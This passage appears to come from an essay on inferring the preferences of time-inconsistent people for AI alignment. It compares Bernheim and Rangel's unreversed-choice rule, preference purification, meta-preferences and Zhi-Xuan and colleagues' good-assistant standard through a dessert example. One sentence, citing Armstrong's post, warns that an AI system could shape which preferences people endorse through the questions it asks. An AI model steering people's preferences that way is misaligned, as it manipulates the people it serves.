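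Bernheim and Rangel's own proposal, the **unreversed-choice rule**, doesn't use weights or selves. It ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, in any situation that the observer counts as relevant. A situation includes both the available options and the circumstances of the choice, such as its timing. The tempted person skips dessert when choosing in the afternoon and orders it when choosing at the table, so this rule doesn't rank the two options either. Bernheim and Rangel accept the ambiguity. They argue that choices alone can't settle whether to trust the afternoon choice, because it is free from lapses of self-control, or the evening choice, because people properly appreciate a pleasure only in the moment.

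The table compares the rules using a dessert worth 6 tonight and three possible benefits of skipping it, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. This afternoon, tonight, tomorrow and the day after count as successive periods.

| Benefit of skipping | Long-run criterion | Every-self rule | Unreversed-choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tomorrow | skip | no verdict | no verdict |
| 13 tomorrow | skip | skip | skip |
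| 13 the day after | skip | skip | no verdict |

In the last row, the person would skip dessert in a straight choice at any time, since 13 at half weight is 6.5. But suppose skipping it also means they will be offered a snack tomorrow, worth 7, that would cancel the whole benefit if they took it. Tomorrow they would take the snack, because 7 is more than 6.5. If they foresee this tonight, skipping dessert is worth only half of 7, or 3.5, so they order dessert. Because they chose dessert while the benefit was available, this one situation is enough to prevent a verdict.

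Bernheim and Rangel prove a general result for sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic people whose rewards are never negative. Option x is unambiguously better than option y exactly when

Σ (βδ)^t × u(x, t) > u(y, 0) + β × Σ δ^t × u(y, t),

where u(x, t) is the reward that x gives t periods from now, the sum on the left starts at t = 0 and the sum on the right at t = 1. The right-hand side is y's ordinary discounted value. On the left, x loses a factor of β for every period of delay instead of just once, because each period is another chance for a temptation to divert the person. From the afternoon, 13 tomorrow counts for 13 × 0.5² = 3.25, which beats the dessert's 3, but 13 the day after counts for only 1.6.

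As a result, the rule ranks a distant benefit above an immediate one only if the distant benefit is much larger. If β is 0.95, δ is 1 and a period is a day, a benefit 30 days away must be about 4.7 times as large as a pleasure today to be unambiguously better. A benefit a year away must be more than 100 million times as large. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the rule may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

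To apply the rule, an observer has to know what the person would choose from every relevant menu and in every sequence of decisions, including many that nobody will ever offer them. In practice the observer has to predict these choices from a model, even though the rule is attractive largely because it seems to need only choices. Somebody also has to decide which situations are relevant, and Bernheim and Rangel suggest two ways to narrow them down.

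One rule is to leave out choices in which the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who know that traffic comes from the right but step into the road after looking only to the left. Because the visitors are mistaken about what will happen to them, an observer can set that choice aside without questioning their values. The rule doesn't exclude a diner's choice of dessert if the diner knows how it will affect them tomorrow. For addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argue from neuroscience that drug-related cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, and that an observer should therefore rely on choices made away from the cues. Whether to set aside a smoker's choice to have an evening cigarette depends on whether craving distorts the smoker's understanding of the options or only changes the weights. Brain research or a test of the smoker's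 knowledge could help settle that, but a longer record of smoking could not.

The other suggestion is to count only decisions that settle everything at a single moment. Both of the diner's choices meet this condition, so the rule still doesn't decide between them. But suppose only the plan to skip dessert includes a coffee this afternoon. The diner can no longer choose between the two complete plans at the table, because by then they have either had the coffee or not. Only the afternoon's choice counts, and it favours skipping dessert. The same would be true if the coffee belonged to the other plan and was worth less than 2. Bernheim and Rangel show that when people can shift consumption smoothly between all periods, the first period's weights decide everything. They take this as support for the long-run criterion if the first period is short.

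I don't find this support very strong. The afternoon's weights take priority because nobody can choose the past, not because people judge dessert better in the afternoon. A cup of coffee also shouldn't make that much difference. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim no longer agrees with all the positions in the earlier work, including the published version of this paper.

### The case against the long view

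The long-run criterion gives an answer in all three rows of the table, so whether it is justified matters most. Its data are fairly easy to collect in one respect, because a binding choice follows the criterion's ranking if all its consequences, including any reward from the act of choosing, are still to come. Ordinary choices are much less useful because of Skalse and Abate's theorems on what happens when an observer changes the weights. But even perfect data on advance choices would only show what people prefer when the consequences are distant.

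People may be too strict when they plan ahead. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate for the sake of a balanced diet. The parent may be right, but the child's wish for chocolate is not a mistake, because the chocolate is pleasant. Adults' pleasures are real too, and they can only be enjoyed in the present. A person who always acted on the weights they had a month earlier might be consistent but rarely enjoy anything.

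This objection is more serious for some versions of the long view than for others. The long-run criterion gives pleasures their full value when they occur, so it would recommend a dessert worth 12 over a benefit worth 10 the next day. Armstrong's frozen weights would favor the benefit. If the dessert is a short-term reward three turns away and the benefit is a long-term reward one turn after that, they count for 1.5 and 8.1. A helper who says "I follow your long-term preferences" could therefore guide you toward either a balanced life or an austere one.

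The long-run criterion can still fail if people misjudge pleasures when they plan. Infante and colleagues report that in Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, more workers chose an unhealthy snack for the following week when they chose in the late afternoon than when they chose after lunch, presumably because they were hungrier. So even a week ahead, there was no single long-run view for a helper to adopt. Suppose a dessert will give someone a benefit of 12, but after a large lunch they expect only 8. They plan to skip it for a different benefit of 10. A helper who holds them to the plan leaves them with 10 instead of 12, which is worse by the long-run criterion itself.

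### A rational agent inside the person

Many economists would say the right weights are those the person would use if they reasoned properly. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", want to make people better off by their own judgement. They consider a decision bad if the person would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman proposes to "purify" preferences of distortions, including myopia and weakness of will.

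Infante and colleagues argue that this approach treats people as perfectly rational agents trapped inside faulty psychological shells. Economists look for psychological explanations of the shell's errors but simply assume that the agent inside has consistent preferences. Infante and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such an agent. Dividing the mind into a fast system and a slow one doesn't provide that evidence, because the slow system evolved later and may only be able to assist the fast one, not make every decision alone.

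Their main example is Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" with Joe's tastes, Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything the fruit would do for his health and exactly how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not determine which is better overall, his choices may depend on the display, as Joe's do, without breaking any principle of reasoning.

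The same problem arises if the weights change with time instead of with the cake's position. With self-control, SuperReasoner could keep to a judgement that tomorrow's benefit outweighs tonight's dessert, but he first needs weights to reach that judgement. If he reasoned perfectly, he would see that his afternoon and evening judgements conflict, but not necessarily which one to give up.

Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes. Someone who buys the same electricity at a higher price has clearly made one, because prices can be ranked objectively. They also accept that a model with two systems may be a reasonable way to describe a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Such a model fits a smoker who regrets smoking better than it fits someone who sometimes orders dessert.

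*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification against the psychological objection by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences do not have to come from an inner agent. I think this is a good answer, but it doesn't settle which weights to choose. The diner could become coherent by giving up either the afternoon's plan or the evening's craving, and Armstrong's frozen and equalised weights are both coherent.

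The target of the criticism is also narrower than it first appears. In *On the Econ within*, a reply to Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful and asks how economists can then measure people's welfare without being paternalistic.

Infante and colleagues suggest that preferences could be "regularised" instead of purified. A doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey, might fit a consistent model to those answers without claiming that it describes preferences the patient really had. A helper could likewise set β to 1 as a convention that makes decisions possible. This is more honest, but the helper can then tell the diner only "this is the rule I use when your choices conflict", not "this is what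 you really want", and the diner might reasonably ask for another rule.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

If the diner may ask for another rule, perhaps the diner should choose it. Armstrong explored this idea in an earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*. The method starts with the preferences that people's choices reveal and corrects them for bias, but something counts as a bias only if the person agrees that it is one. A diner who wishes the sight of dessert didn't sway them rejects the extra weight dessert gets at the table. Another diner may accept that weight because they think people should enjoy things when they are in front of them. A helper would be right to treat the two diners differently, even though they might order exactly the same meals.

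People also have views about how far to take such corrections. In the post's example, someone wants to stop procrastinating, but not if it makes them less imaginative. Higher-level preferences can even justify apparent inconsistency. Someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy would take a different slice if a larger one appeared. This breaks a rule most people would agree with, that adding an option they don't choose shouldn't change their choice among the others, but on reflection the person may be happy with that. The post lets higher-level preferences overrule lower ones, but says it is unclear how to weigh them against each other.

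Bernheim and Rangel have a strong objection to letting the diner decide which of their own choices should count. If the diner decides this in the afternoon, that decision is also made well before dessert, so it isn't a neutral way to decide between choices made in advance and choices made in the moment. Asking the diner which of these higher-level decisions should count only repeats the problem, and the answers might conflict at every level.

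The objection is weaker when a person's view of their own weights stays the same. Michael Bratman's Sam says while pouring the wine that it would be best to abstain, so he disowns the craving while acting on it. If the diner still thinks at the table that they are giving dessert too much weight, the helper has evidence from both sides of the dispute. If they disown the craving in the afternoon and the plan in the evening, their higher-level preferences reverse along with their choices, and the helper still has to decide which weights are the considered ones.

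The evidence for such preferences has to include what people say and think, but asking people about their preferences can change what they say and think. *Learning (meta-)preferences* warns that an AI system could influence which preferences people endorse through the questions it asks. One precaution it suggests is to rely on data that the system can't affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year.

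Armstrong later developed these ideas into a research agenda for combining all of a person's preferences into one utility function. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he explains that the agenda starts from the small mental models in which people label outcomes as good or bad. A person planning a trip to the cinema, for example, may picture only the film, themselves and a friend, and prefer the version in which the friend comes. These models are a way round Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because they are facts about what happens in a person's head, not just about behaviour. A default procedure combines the preferences in these models, and the person's preferences about their own preferences can override much of it.

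He doesn't aim for reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their preferences until all levels agree. Very simple preferences can meet that standard too easily, and he thinks the risk of losing something valuable outweighs the gain in elegance. The diner could end the conflict by ceasing to care about food, but few people would call that an improvement. The agenda still has to start from the person at some particular time, and it needs a way to identify their mental models, which can't be inferred from choices alone.

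### Values that a reward function may leave out

All these rules except the unreversed-choice rule assume that a person's values take the form of rewards that only need the right weights. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues doubt this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). A standard reward function scores each step separately, so it has trouble with values that depend on how the steps are connected, such as keeping a promise, unless the description of each situation already includes the relevant history. A diner who resolved on Sunday to give up sugar may care about keeping the resolution, but weighing the taste of dessert against tomorrow's health leaves that out.

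Some values may also have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may think neither option is better, yet not think they are equally good. If the options were equal, adding a small sum of money to one would make it the better option, but here it might not. Choosing β more carefully does not help in such a case, because the values do not add up to a single total that β could correct.

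Despite these doubts, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. A choice about dessert may well be of this kind, but deciding how much of a life to spend on pleasure probably isn't.

They also think that an inconsistent choice should sometimes count for less. In the models of human reasoning they favour, decisions made after longer deliberation are better evidence of what people value, so a helper could discount an order placed in a hurry. But some people deliberate at the table and make their plans without much thought. When people's values themselves have changed, and not just their knowledge, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no sense in which the later values are better informed. A helper could add up the preferences of a person's past, present and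 future selves, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give each self, which is the original problem again.

They propose aligning an AI system with the standards of a good assistant instead of with any set of preferences. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what the person wants, gives them the information they need to choose, and does not pretend to know the right answer when the choice is hard. At dinner, it might remind the diner of the plan they made that afternoon and then let them order. This approach does not require finding the diner's true β. It needs data on people's judgements about good assistance rather than their choices between desserts.

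The standards can still conflict in the cases that matter most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to respect people's autonomy, but also to recognise that someone's values can take priority over their immediate requests. If the diner asked the assistant in the afternoon to refuse any later request for dessert, and now asks for dessert, the assistant can respect one request only by overriding the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide collectively what it expects of an assistant. That would include deciding when people may bind themselves and when they may change their minds.
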